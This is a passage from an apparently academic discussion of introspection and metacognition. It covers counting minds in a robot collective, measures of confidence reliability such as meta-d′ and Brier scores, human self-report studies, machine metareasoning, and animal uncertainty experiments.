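They also consider a system that definitely contains 201 small minds and one large one. The robots' messages would then be both communication between the small minds and part of the large mind's introspection. The large mind might represent that some of its thinking about the flowers disagrees with the rest, and perhaps feel this as ambivalence.

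### Must there be a definite number of minds?

Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that some ancillary systems have no definite number of minds. An engineer could start with 201 separate minds and add tiny connections until there was only one mind. A single connection would be unlikely to turn 201 minds into one, so there are probably unclear cases in between.

One could instead count bodies, which would give 201 persons however closely the bodies are connected. Schwitzgebel and Nelson set this view aside without trying to refute it, because they are interested in persons as thinkers and see no importance in a physical gap that signals cross without meaningful delay. This seems fair for the question of introspection, where what matters is whose mental state Aleph has represented.

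A more promising reply is that gradual changes can have sudden effects, as when steadily cooling water freezes. One more connection might similarly make the whole system start working differently. Schwitzgebel and Nelson agree that this could happen, but they see no reason to expect it in every system, or exactly where 201 minds become one. The reply works only if every possible way of connecting the robots has such a tipping point, so one exception would be enough to defeat it.

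Other philosophers think that facts about experience must be definite even if the processing behind them changes smoothly. On this view, either there is something it is like to be robot A1 or there is not, so one can always count the subjects. Kammerer and Frankish could not accept this, because they are illusionists, but Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that it causes problems even for non-illusionists. Two systems could differ by one connection and give almost identical reports about themselves, yet one would contain 201 streams of experience and the other only one, and no robot would notice that it had split off or merged.

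They also imagine 200 robots that have 999,999 experiences arising in a shared processor. Each robot also has one experience of its own, such as a faint shape at the edge of its vision. Suppose someone switches off the 200 individual experiences. If this leaves one mind, the number of minds has fallen by 199 with almost no change in what anyone experiences. If it leaves 200, they all have the same experiences from the same processor, and it is hard to say what makes them different minds.

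A defender of a sharp boundary could accept these awkward results and say that the boundary exists even though nobody can find it. Some philosophers likewise think that an exact number of grains of sand makes a heap, though we can never know the number. Schwitzgebel and Nelson's argument depends on this view of vagueness being wrong. If the view is right, Aleph's query is either definitely introspection or definitely communication, but an investigator could not tell which.

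People may also feel that an indefinite number of subjects is inconceivable. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, reply that the objector wants us to imagine, in one unified experience, what it is like to have experiences that are not fully unified, which is contradictory. Our inability to do this is no evidence that such experiences are impossible.

### What to record when the number is unclear

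The problem may already arise on Earth. Schwitzgebel and Nelson mention octopuses, people who have had the main connection between the halves of their brain surgically cut, and the Hogan twins, conjoined sisters whose brains overlap. The twins have different personalities, but each can report some of the other's sensory experiences. It is hard to say whether a twin who does this is introspecting.

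If a system is somewhere between one subject and 201, Schwitzgebel and Nelson warn that giving the midpoint, 101, would make it sound like a group of 101 ordinary people. For cases between none and one, they suggest an interval or a set of possible numbers, and the set {1, 201} works the same way here. If some robots are more closely integrated with Aleph than others, a list with a value for each robot, or a map of the network, would give more information.

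An investigator should therefore describe the connections before she tries to count the minds. For Aleph and the robots, her notes might look like this:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parts that do some thinking | Aleph and 200 robots |
| Links between them | How fast they are, how much they carry, and how much the receiver must interpret |
| Control of action | The stronger plan wins, wherever it began |
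| Disagreement | Sixteen robots at 50 per cent and four at 70, with the rule Aleph used to combine them |
| Number of minds | {1, 201}, with the assumptions that lead to each |
| Aleph's query to A3 | Introspection if there is one mind, communication if there are 201 |

She should also write out Kammerer and Frankish's formula for both one mind and 201 minds. If there is one mind, the query is one of its introspective devices and goes inside the braces, along with any devices the robots use to monitor themselves. If there are 201 minds, each has its own formula, and Aleph's does not include the query because the query represents another mind's state. She can measure how often the query returns the right figure without deciding how many minds there are.

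## Measuring how reliable introspection is

Introspection can be reliable in one way and unreliable in another, as the cyclist's anger at the driver shows. Even if Aleph's query always returned the right figure, the answer might arrive too late to use.

| Sense of reliability | How the cyclist could fall short |
|---|---|
| Accuracy about the state | She takes her anger for fear |
| Accuracy about its cause | She blames the driver, but she is angry mainly because she skipped lunch |
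| Bias | She always thinks she is angrier than she is |
| Sensitivity | She gives much the same answer whether she is angry or calm |
| Speed | She notices her anger only after she has shouted |
| Cost | She watches her temper so closely that she misses a red light |

Bias and sensitivity are separate here, as they were for the taps on the finger. Bathroom scales that add two kilos to everyone's weight are biased, but they still show who is heavier.

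### Why reports are hard to interpret

Reports can differ because the states themselves differ, because the introspective process differs, or because of what happens between introspection and report. The same three explanations are possible for the man who came home from a meditation retreat saying that he was hardly ever angry. Only differences in the introspective process bear on how reliable the introspection is.

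Some errors at the reporting stage are easy to deal with. *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (Mckilliam, 2025) gives the example of a participant who presses the wrong button. Such slips are random, so they largely cancel out over many trials. More trials won't remove differences in how people use words, such as when one person says "brief glimpse" for what another calls "no experience", and neither person will notice the mismatch.

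Errors in introspection itself are harder to find, because nobody else can introspect a person's anger in the way that two people who disagree about the temperature of a swimming pool can both put a hand in the water. Mckilliam expects such errors when a state is difficult to examine. Absorption in an activity, for example, stops when a person turns her attention to being absorbed.

### What confidence shows

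Psychologists partly avoid this problem by studying confidence. For example, a participant judges which of two squares contains more dots, then rates how confident she is. The experimenter knows the right answer, so he can check whether she is more confident when she is right than when she is wrong.

Suppose two systems, A and B, each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly. Each is highly confident in 60 of its right answers, but A is also highly confident in 5 of its 25 errors, and B in 20. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) defines two rates for comparing them. The type 2 hit rate is the proportion of right answers given with high confidence, and the type 2 false-alarm rate is the proportion of wrong answers given with high confidence. "Type 2" means that the judgment is about the system's own answer rather than the question.

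- For A, the hit rate is 60/75 = 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is 5/25 = 0.20.
- For B, the hit rate is 60/75 = 0.80 and the false-alarm rate is 20/25 = 0.80.

A's highly confident answers are right 92 per cent of the time (60 of 65), and its other answers 43 per cent of the time (15 of 35), so someone relying on A can use its confidence to decide which answers to double-check. B's answers are right 75 per cent of the time whether it is confident or not, so its confidence doesn't help with that decision.

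B is also confident more often than A, on 80 trials rather than 65, but greater caution alone would not make its confidence informative. If B were highly confident about only 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones, both of its rates would be 0.20, so it would still be as likely to be confident when wrong as when right. Skill at the task can't explain the difference between A and B either, since they have the same number of right answers.

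The experimenter would have missed all of this by only asking each system how good it was at counting dots. A person who overrates herself on a single question may be unable to tell her good answers from her bad ones, or she may just dislike giving herself low marks.

Confidence can also be well calibrated, meaning that answers rated 60 per cent likely to be right are right 60 per cent of the time. Fleming and Lau imagine a woman who gets 60 per cent of her answers right. She rates every right answer 90 per cent likely to be right and every wrong one 80 per cent. Her average rating of 86 per cent is far too high, but anyone who knew this pattern could use her ratings to pick out all her errors. A man who also gets 60 per cent right and always gives a rating of 60 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but his ratings are useless for finding his errors.

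A common way to score such ratings, the Brier score, takes the gap between each rating and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), squares it, and averages the results. Lower scores are better:

- The woman scores 0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.262.
- The man scores 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.240.

The man gets the better Brier score, so anyone who relied on that score alone would choose his ratings, even though they carry no information about which answers are wrong.

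Overconfidence tends to look worst on hard tasks, but *Reverse engineering of metacognition* explains that random errors in confidence ratings could produce this pattern by themselves. For example, someone who is purely guessing cannot rate her confidence below the "guess" end of the scale, so any random error will make her look overconfident.

### Meta-d′ and its ratio to d′

The type 2 rates depend partly on how hard the task is. A person who is guessing gets some answers right by luck, and she can't tell by introspection which ones. Researchers therefore have to allow for difficulty when they compare one person's introspection on a hard task with another's on an easy task.

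Type 2 rates can't simply be put into the usual formula for d′, which measures how well an observer tells two kinds of stimulus apart. The formula assumes that the internal responses follow two bell curves of equal width. Even when this is true for the two kinds of stimulus, it is not true for right and wrong answers.

Maniscalco and Lau, in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, describe a measure called meta-d′ that gets round this. It works as follows:

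1. Calculate d′ from the answers alone.
2. Imagine an ideal observer whose confidence uses all the evidence behind each answer, and no other evidence.
3. Find the d′ this observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the real participant gave. That value is meta-d′.
4. Divide meta-d′ by d′.

The ratio is called metacognitive efficiency. A value of 1 means the participant's confidence is as good as the evidence behind her answers allows. A value of 0.7 means about 30 per cent of that evidence is lost by the time she rates her confidence.

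If A and B chose between two options without favouring either, getting 75 per cent right would give each a d′ of about 1.35. The table compares them with an ideal observer that has the same d′ and is also highly confident about 60 of its right answers.

| | System A | System B | Ideal observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident errors, out of 25 | 5 | 20 | About 14 |
| Type 2 false-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
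| Meta-d′ | About 2.7 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Meta-d′/d′ | About 2 | 0 | 1 |

The ideal observer is highly confident about more than half of its errors because noise sometimes produces strong evidence for the wrong answer. A is highly confident about far fewer of its errors, so its confidence seems to draw on more evidence than its answers did. A might keep processing the stimulus after it has answered and notice some of its mistakes. Or the experimenter might have mixed easy and hard trials, so that A could do well just by being less confident on the hard ones. A ratio well above 1 is therefore a reason to check the experiment before concluding that the system introspects well.

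The method therefore assumes that difficulty stays roughly constant, that the evidence for the answers follows bell curves, and that answers and confidence draw on the same evidence. Even when all this is true, a low ratio could have more than one cause. The participant may lose evidence before rating her confidence, or her standard for "highly confident" may drift from trial to trial. The ratio can also be extreme when d′ is close to zero.

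*Measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2024) lists requirements for a good measure, including that the score should not change when the task gets easier or when participants prefer the top of the confidence scale. The published version, *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (2025), compares 17 measures and finds all of them valid but none perfect. Bias usually had little effect on the scores, but many depended strongly on how well people did the task. Scores from two halves of the same data agreed closely, but scores from different occasions often did not. Researchers should therefore be wary of ranking people's introspective ability from a single session.

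Even a good measure of introspection can still be affected by the states being introspected. Fleming and Lau describe a participant who vividly hallucinates a target and reports with high confidence that it was there. The experimenter records a confident error, but the participant may have introspected accurately on an experience that did not match the world.

### Fleming's proposal

In *Metacognitive Psychophysics in Humans, Animals, and AI* (2023), a commentary on Kammerer and Frankish, Stephen Fleming proposes using measures of this kind to map introspection in all three groups. They are useful because they can separate a system's introspective capacity from its response biases and its skill at the task.

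Researchers can measure confidence without speech. *Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2023) describes experiments in which animals show how confident they are by opting out of a decision or by waiting longer for a reward that depends on being right. *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence* (Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke) applied an established test of uncertainty monitoring to AI systems. A rat, a person and a neural network could therefore all have scores on the same scale, provided that each had a way to signal its confidence and understood, or had learned, what the signal was for.

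The proposal covers only part of introspection. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that people can introspect much more than whether their perceptual decisions are correct. An experimenter could ask a man how confident he is that he is sad, but she would have no independent record to check his confidence against, as with the dental patient's pain.

The scores also reveal little about how a system introspects. Fleming argues that people infer their confidence from cues such as how quickly an answer came to mind. This can work well because quick answers are often right, but an observer who timed the answers could use the same cue, so a high meta-d′ doesn't prove privileged access. An experimenter could test for reliance on speed by making wrong answers come quickly and checking whether confidence in them rises.

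### Do people know why they do things?

The best-known evidence against human introspection concerns how people explain their own judgments and choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind them. When someone explains why she likes a colleague, she picks a cause that seems plausible, much as an outsider would. She will be right if the real cause is obvious and plausible, and probably wrong otherwise.

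In one experiment they reviewed, Valins and Ray recruited people who were afraid of snakes. The participants watched slides of snakes, mixed with slides of the word "SHOCK" that were each followed by an electric shock. Meanwhile they heard a rhythmic sound, which some believed was their own heartbeat and others knew was just noise. The sound sped up for the shock slides but never for the snakes. Afterwards, the experimenters asked everyone to approach a 30-inch boa constrictor and touch it if they could. Those who thought they had heard their own heartbeat stay steady at the sight of snakes went closer than the others. But when asked how frightened of snakes they were, their answers showed no drop in fear.

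In most of the comparable studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, the experiment likewise changed what people did without significantly changing what they reported. They asked the investigators whether the people whose behaviour changed most were also the ones whose reports changed most. Only three investigators still had the data, and in all three cases the correlation was close to zero.

The snake experiment does not clearly show an introspective error, however. Nisbett and Wilson assume that the participants became less afraid without noticing. But the participants may have been just as frightened as before and more willing to approach the snake, in which case their reports were correct. Or their fear may have fallen too little for the question to detect.

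Their most famous example avoids this problem. Shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they did not mention its position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that this is not a failure of introspection, because the position of the stockings was a cause of the decision process but not part of it. A shopper could be fully aware of comparing the pairs and settling on one without knowing what had influenced her choice. When she tries to work out the influence afterwards, she is reasoning or remembering.

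The objection fits Kammerer and Frankish's definition, under which introspection represents a mind's current states rather than their history. But it does not make people's explanations more trustworthy. A doctor's explanation of why she chose a treatment, or a machine's explanation of why it refused a request, may still be wrong even if it is sincere and plausible.

Other critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never clearly defined what a mental process is. A reanalysis of one related study found that people did have some access to the causes of their judgments. Wilson later accepted that the 1977 claims went too far.

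Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, note that *Telling More Than We Can Know* is perhaps the most cited paper in recent consciousness research, yet nobody had built a continuing research programme on it. They suggest using choice blindness to do so. A participant picks the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly hands over the other photograph and asks for the reasons. Most people do not notice the switch, and many go on to explain a choice they never made. For example, a man who chose a dark-haired woman might say that he prefers blondes. This cannot be an accurate account of why he chose her, though he may still be right about what he likes in the face he is now looking at.

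### Catching an introspective error

Some people report that they have no visual imagery, a condition called aphantasia. Most others say that imagining a house is a little like seeing it. One group could be mistaken, or both could be right because their minds differ. Mckilliam argues that researchers can find out which is true in three steps. First, they treat reports as a fallible guide. Next, they look for effects on the body and behaviour that accompany the reports and probably share a cause with them. Then they use those effects to check doubtful reports.

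Researchers have several candidate measures for checking what people report about their imagery. When each eye sees a different pattern, such as red lines and green lines, people see one pattern and then the other. Imagining the green lines beforehand makes people more likely to see green first, but this effect is almost absent in people with aphantasia. The electrical conductance of their skin also changes less in response to frightening stories, though it responds normally to frightening pictures. Their pupils do not react when they try to imagine something bright, though they react normally to real light.

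Suppose a woman reports vivid imagery but shows none of these effects. If researchers can rule out a fault in the tests, the best explanation may be that she is wrong about her own experience. A man who denies having imagery but shows all three effects is a harder case. He could be wrong, or his imagery could be unconscious. Mckilliam suggests looking for independent signs, in the brain or in how people think, that some people have only unconscious imagery. If such people exist and the man resembles them, he is probably right, but if a thorough search finds no such people, he is probably mistaken.

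Mckilliam argues that these tests can overrule a person's report even if researchers trust them only because the results agree with most people's reports. The example is the thermometer. People first trusted thermometers because the readings matched their sensations of hot and cold, but a thermometer can still give us good reason to think that a bucket of water is not as hot or cold as it feels.

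This is a good answer where one person's report conflicts with a pattern that holds for everyone else, but it would not help with an error that everybody made. If all people overrated the vividness of their imagery by the same amount, vivid imagers would still show stronger effects than weak ones, and nothing in the data would look wrong. The evidence on imagery is also mixed. In one study, people with low imagery scores took longer to mentally rotate an object the further they had to turn it, just as other people do.

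### Can a disorder improve introspection?

Some writers have suggested that certain people introspect unusually well because of a mental disorder. People with depersonalisation disorder feel detached from themselves, and a few philosophers have taken their experiences to confirm the Buddhist view that the self is unreal. Others have claimed that schizophrenia reveals structures of experience that stay hidden in healthy people. Billon (2023) argues against both ideas in *Introspection in the Disordered Mind and the Superintrospectionitis Thesis*.

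Billon argues that a mental disorder is very unlikely to improve introspection, because it involves a harmful dysfunction in a finely tuned system. He compares the mind to a stereo. Pulling out a wire at random may stop the CD player and leave the radio working, but it is very unlikely to make the radio pick up stations better than before. Billon allows that someone with a disorder might get better at introspection over time by compensating, as some people who go blind early develop sharper hearing. But the claims he is discussing concern the earliest symptoms, before there has been time to compensate.

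Billon's argument is strong if the job of introspection is to be accurate. But if healthy introspection hides or distorts something because that is useful, a fault could make it more accurate and less useful. Billon calls his argument tentative, and it does not rule this out. Defenders of superior introspection would still need evidence that healthy introspection hides something real. A woman who reports that she has no sense of self may be correctly describing her own altered experience, which would tell us little about anyone else's.

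### How a wrong representation can be useful

Kammerer and Frankish suggest that a mind could benefit from getting its own states wrong, as in the case of the robot that stayed at home because it mistook its low mood for danger in the streets. Similarly, many fuel gauges read empty while a few litres remain in the tank. Drivers who trust them are mistaken about how much fuel they have, but are less likely to end up stranded.

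Suppose the cyclist gets angry in 10 of her next 100 encounters with drivers. Failing to notice her anger costs her 10 points, because she may start a fight, while calming down when she is not angry costs her 1 point of wasted time. An engineer offers her two devices:

- The careful device misses her anger 4 times and never gives a false alarm. It is right 96 per cent of the time and costs her 40 points.
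- The jumpy device never misses her anger but gives 20 false alarms. It is right only 80 per cent of the time and costs her 20 points.

She should take the jumpy device, even though it is wrong five times as often. An accurate device with a cautious rule, such as "calm down if there is any chance you are angry", could do just as well. But the device would have to represent how likely she is to be angry, and the rest of her mind would have to apply the rule in time. For a simple mind, or one that has to act fast, building the caution into the representation may take fewer resources.

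Only some kinds of error leave a device useful. A gauge that always reads two litres low still falls as the tank empties, but one that moves at random is useless. An error that helps with one task can also do harm in another. If the cyclist's doctor asks how often she loses her temper, the jumpy device will lead her to answer 30 times in 100 instead of 10, and she may get treatment she does not need.

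## Finding out what introspective information is used for

The jumpy device helps the cyclist in traffic but misleads her doctor, so we can't judge a device without knowing how the mind uses its output. Kammerer and Frankish require only that the mind could use the output to guide its current behaviour, which they call online behavioural control.

Suppose a woman is selling her car and notices that she is desperate to be rid of it by Friday. She could use this information in three ways:

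- To regulate herself, she waits an hour before answering a low offer.
- To influence other people, she tells her sister, who might lend her money, and hides it from the buyer.
- To reason about herself, she asks whether the offer seems fair only because she wants it to, and looks up some prices.

These uses require different kinds of introspection. An uneasy feeling might be enough to make her wait. To hide her desperation from the buyer, she also has to keep track of what he can work out. To discount her own judgment, she needs something like the belief "I want this to be a fair offer", which she can combine with other beliefs.

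### The monitoring and control loop

Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, describe how a mind can regulate its own learning. They divide the mind into an object level, which does the learning, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object level. The object level has no model of the meta-level. Monitoring carries information up to the meta-level, and control carries instructions down. The meta-level can use control to start, continue or stop an activity, but it needs monitoring to find out the result.

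A student learning French vocabulary might go round the loop like this:

1. She decides how well she needs to know each word, allowing for what she will forget before the test.
2. She studies a word.
3. She judges how well she knows it now.
4. If she doesn't know it well enough, she goes back to it, perhaps with a different method. Otherwise she moves on.

Even if she follows these steps perfectly, she will stop too soon if her judgment in step 3 is too optimistic. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens report, students studied each item until they were sure they would remember it, and then recalled only 49 per cent, possibly because they judged each item while it was still in short-term memory. In preliminary work, people who waited briefly before judging made better predictions.

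Nelson and Narens conclude that psychologists should study introspection even where it is wrong, because people act on it. They compare themselves to a specialist in optics who examines a telescope to find out how it distorts the view.

They also describe a "spylike" mechanism, which monitors a system but has no control over it. A mind with only this kind of mechanism would not introspect by Kammerer and Frankish's definition. The meditator who never acts on what she finds is different, because she could act on it if she had a reason to.

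### Feelings that guide effort

The student's judgment that she knows a word could be a belief about her memory or just a feeling. Proust, in *The Representational Structure of Feelings*, argues that such feelings evaluate how a mental task is going and push the person to carry on or give up. When a name is on the tip of your tongue, the feeling signals that you can't produce the name yet. How strong the feeling is, and how pleasant or unpleasant, also indicates whether it is worth continuing to try.

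On Proust's account, the feeling comes from comparing how the task is going with how it was expected to go. The comparison relies on cues, such as processing speed, that the person is usually unaware of. The feeling is positive or negative, has an intensity, and includes an urge to act. It contains no concepts, so a person could have it without any idea of what memory is.

Background knowledge can override such a feeling but does not make it disappear. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of people predicting how hard others will find an anagram. The anagram feels easy to people who already know the solution, so they should adjust their predictions. They no longer manage this when they have to do another task at the same time.

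If Proust is right, children should be able to use these feelings before they can describe their own minds. *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) describes an experiment in which three-and-a-half-year-olds learned which object went with which animal. After each answer in a memory test, they rated their confidence on a row of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they were right.

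The children apparently had information about their accuracy that their ratings didn't reflect. But looking at a face didn't help them with the task, so the experiment is better evidence of monitoring than of control. Other studies come closer to showing control. Three-year-olds can skip questions they are likely to get wrong, and their skill at this is unrelated to how well they do on false-belief tests. Even 20-month-olds are more likely to turn to a parent for help when they can't remember where a toy is.

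Critics such as Carruthers reply that simple learning about rewards could explain these results. A toddler might turn to her mother because this has worked before in similar situations, without representing that she has forgotten anything. Critics also ask why keeping one's balance would not count as metacognition, since it too depends on unconscious predictions. Proust's side answers that metacognition assesses the quality of information and involves conscious feelings. This excludes balance, but it also means researchers would have to establish that a machine was conscious before crediting it with this kind of metacognition. Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024) also say in *Metacognitive Feelings* that there is no definite account of how these feelings affect thinking.

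### Telling other people how sure you are

If feelings and unconscious signals can already regulate a person's thinking, it is puzzling that people can also say "I'm sure" or "I doubt it". Shea, Boldt and colleagues propose in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition* that people have this ability because it lets them coordinate with one another.

Shea and colleagues start by distinguishing information from representation. Suppose part of the brain estimates the length of a line from the average firing rate of many neurons. If the neurons' firing rates differ widely, the estimate is probably unreliable. The size of these differences carries information about reliability whether or not anything uses it. Shea and colleagues count it as a metacognitive representation only if the brain uses it for control, for instance to decide how much weight to give the estimate.

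One person's brain can learn to do this without words. But it has no access to the disagreement among another person's neurons, so two people working together have to tell each other how reliable their estimates are.

Imagine two hikers who have to choose between two paths. Anna is right 90 per cent of the time when she feels as sure as she does now, and Ben is right 60 per cent of the time when he feels as he does. They disagree. If they know nothing about each other's confidence, they might as well toss a coin, and they will be right half the time. If they compare confidence and follow Anna, and if their errors are independent, their chance of being right is:

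(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.42 = 86 per cent

Shea and colleagues cite experiments in which pairs of people made better joint judgments about what they saw when they told each other how sure they were. People can also pass on advice about thinking. For example, someone who runs out of animals to name can learn from a friend to go through farm animals and then pets.

Shea and colleagues also suggest that reportable metacognition evolved for this purpose, and that its private uses, such as writing a shopping list because you don't trust your memory, came later as a side effect. They accept that the evidence is limited. The experiments on pairs show that confidence reports are useful now, which would be true whichever use came first.

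Sharing confidence can also mislead a group. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people tend to be most confident in the answers that most others would give, whether those answers are right or wrong. If Anna and Ben had both learned the route from the same bad map, sharing their confidence would make them surer of the wrong path.

Proust's account and this one are compatible, because feelings could guide a single mind while reports coordinate several. But they lead to different expectations about unfamiliar minds. A solitary creature might have the feelings but no way to report them. Two robots with a fast enough link could send each other their raw signals without needing to summarise them as "I'm sure".

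### When monitoring is worth its cost

Suppose a system earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and gets 0.2 for declining to answer. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns an average of:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is more than 0.2 only if p is above 0.6, so the system should decline whenever its chance of being right is below 60 per cent.

Now suppose that it has a 90 per cent chance on half of the trials and a 50 per cent chance on the rest. The easy trials earn 0.8 each and the hard ones earn nothing. If the system always answers, it averages 0.4 points a trial. If it can tell which trials are hard and declines them, it averages 0.5:

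(½ × 0.8) + (½ × 0.2) = 0.5

Monitoring therefore adds 0.1 points a trial, and is worth having only if running it loses the system less than that. The loss includes whatever the system could have gained by spending the same time or energy on the task. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) points out that a computer can save effort by thinking about how to solve a problem, but that this leaves fewer resources for solving it.

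This calculation assumes that the monitor never makes a mistake. If it correctly identifies both easy and hard trials with probability a, and the system always follows it, the average is 0.4a + 0.1. A monitor that is right 90 per cent of the time brings the average to 0.46. One that is right 75 per cent of the time brings it to 0.4, the same as always answering, so it would have no benefit even if running it took no resources. A less accurate monitor would bring the average below 0.4.

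The value of monitoring also depends on the task. The table assumes a perfect monitor and the same rewards as before.

| Trials | Best the system can do without monitoring | With monitoring | Value of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 90%, half at 50% | 0.40, by always answering | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Nine in ten at 90%, the rest at 50% | 0.72, by always answering | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Half at 90%, half at 65% | 0.55, by always answering | 0.55 | 0 |
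| All at 50% | 0.20, by always declining | 0.20 | 0 |
| Half at 90%, half at 20% | 0.20, by always declining | 0.50 | 0.30 |

In the third row, the system's chances vary from trial to trial, but it should answer every time, so knowing its chances would never change what it does. A system that couldn't decline to answer would gain nothing from knowing its chances in any row.

Kammerer and Frankish say that how efficient a form of introspection is depends on the system that uses it. They think introspection of any kind would be useless to a vast range of possible minds. A creature that eats whatever drifts into its mouth might have beliefs and moods, but if it can do nothing else, it has no use for information about them.

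Introspection may not help a system even when declining trials does. If the hard trials all had blurry pictures, the system could learn to decline blurry pictures, just as the monkey may have learned which pictures rarely bring a reward.

### Machines that decide how much to compute

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's 1991 book *Do the Right Thing* applies this reasoning to computation, treating each computation as an action with its own value. According to CogSci Summaries, that value depends on how long the computation takes and how much better the resulting action is than the one the machine already favoured. Liu's *Rational Metareasoning* (1999) says a machine should not compute when the delay would outweigh the benefit, or when the result could not change what the machine does.

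For example, suppose a delivery robot is about to take the bridge, but could first spend two minutes calculating whether the tunnel would be quicker. If there is a 30 per cent chance of finding that the tunnel would save ten minutes, the calculation saves three minutes on average and is worth doing. If the chance is 10 per cent, it saves only one minute on average, and the robot should set off without it. If the tunnel is closed, even an accurate calculation is useless.

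To decide this, the robot has to estimate how likely it is to change its mind. It could do so without introspection by following a rule such as "never recalculate short journeys". If it instead checks how uncertain its current estimate for the bridge is, it uses information about its own present state.

McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, argues that a robot will often have to recognise that it can't answer a question by thinking or from memory, and that it must look for information elsewhere. To find out whether a neighbour is at home, for example, it should ring the bell instead of searching its memory again. McCarthy proposes parts of a logical language in which robots could represent such facts about their own minds. He doesn't want robots to copy people exactly, because some features of human consciousness would be unwelcome in a robot and some useful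 abilities are beyond humans.

Current systems do some of what McCarthy wanted. In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) describe systems that generate several answers and compare them, abandon a line of reasoning, look up evidence, call a tool, or decline to answer. Like Kammerer and Frankish, they require that a system be able to use what it learns by monitoring itself, so they don't count a confidence score as metacognitive if the system merely reports it. They call self-correction fragile because it often depends on careful prompts or on separate programs that check the answers.

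In *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, Shakarian (2026) finds that researchers have made the most progress on detecting errors and have done very little on deciding how to allocate computing resources. He considers it a longer-term goal to build agents that tell one another about their internal states, as Shea and colleagues describe people doing.

One system that Shakarian describes checks a language model's work on mathematical problems for signs of error and passes suspect cases to a stronger model. Fewer than half of its warnings are correct, yet its final answers are right about 88 per cent of the time. A false alarm here only leads to an unnecessary call to the stronger model. But even a very accurate warning may not help a system that has no good way to correct the error.

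Many of these warnings come from a separate program that reads the model's output. Such a program could check another model's answers just as well, so its warnings are useful for control but are weak evidence that the model has special access to itself.

### Testing whether a self-representation guides behaviour

Nelson and Narens report that students spend longer on items they expect to find difficult. The expectation may make them study longer. But difficult items might take longer to learn and also seem difficult to the students, in which case the expectation would not affect how long they study.

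To separate these possibilities, an experimenter has to change the self-representation without changing the state it represents. This is easiest with a machine. An engineer could set a robot's anger signal to "calm" without changing the anger itself. If the robot stops taking precautions, the signal was guiding it. If it keeps taking them, either it wasn't using the signal for this or it has another source of the same information. The engineer should also check that the robot still does unrelated tasks normally, because it might have stopped taking precautions only because the change disrupted its behavior in general.

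The snake experiment that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed did something similar with people, misleading some of them about their own heartbeat. This seems to have changed how close they went to the snake. It is less clear which belief about themselves made the difference, because their reports of fear did not change.

Shea and colleagues suggest a test in which pairs of people do an unfamiliar joint task. The experimenter would stop some pairs from talking about how sure they are, and others from talking about the task itself. If shared confidence has the role they propose, blocking it should harm performance in a way that blocking talk about the task does not.

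Changing the rewards can reveal whether information is available even when a system isn't using it. In the earlier example, suppose that declining now loses 0.2 points instead of earning 0.2. The system should answer whenever its chance of being right is above 40 per cent, so it should start answering the trials on which it has a 50 per cent chance. If the reward for declining then rises to 0.9, it should decline even the trials on which it has a 90 per cent chance. A system that can use its confidence flexibly should adjust soon after it learns the new rewards, whereas one that has only learned to decline a certain kind of trial will go on declining the same trials until it has had enough practice to learn a new habit.

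## Applying the tests to animals

An animal can't say that it is unsure, but it can skip a question, bet on its answer or look for more information. In most experiments on animal introspection, researchers offer one of these options and check whether the animal takes it when it would otherwise probably make a mistake. These experiments therefore cover only an animal's access to its own memories and perceptual judgments, which is a small part of introspection.

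### Skipping hard trials

*The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes the first of these experiments, which Smith's team ran in 1995 with a bottlenose dolphin called Natua. He had to touch one paddle for a tone of 2,100 Hz and another for any lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. A third paddle let him skip the trial and go on to an easy one. Natua answered when the tone was clearly low and skipped most often at about 2,085 Hz, close to the point where he could no longer tell low from high. Near that point he also swam slowly, waggled his head and moved his jaw. Observers who did not know which tone he had heard rated his hesitation, and their ratings rose and fell with how often he skipped. Rhesus monkeys behave similarly when they judge whether a box on a screen contains many dots or few.

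Le Pelley and other psychologists replied that an animal could learn this pattern from rewards alone. Suppose that a right answer earns one fish, and that skipping is worth 0.6 of a fish because the easy trial takes extra time. Answering has earned Natua an average of 0.95 of a fish at 1,500 Hz, but only 0.5 at 2,085 Hz. If he does whatever has been most rewarding for similar tones, he will answer at 1,500 Hz and skip at 2,085 Hz without needing to represent his own uncertainty.

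Smith and colleagues object that 2,085 Hz is only a small fraction of a semitone below 2,100 Hz, and that Natua heard the tones about a minute apart. They doubt that any animal could learn to recognise such a narrow band as a separate kind of sound. But the reward explanation requires only that impressions somewhere between clearly low and clearly high have led to poor rewards. Their other objection is more convincing. The same equations would fit the choices of a person who skipped because she was consciously in doubt, so a good fit is no evidence either way about whether the animal has metacognition. Researchers had to change the task to make progress.

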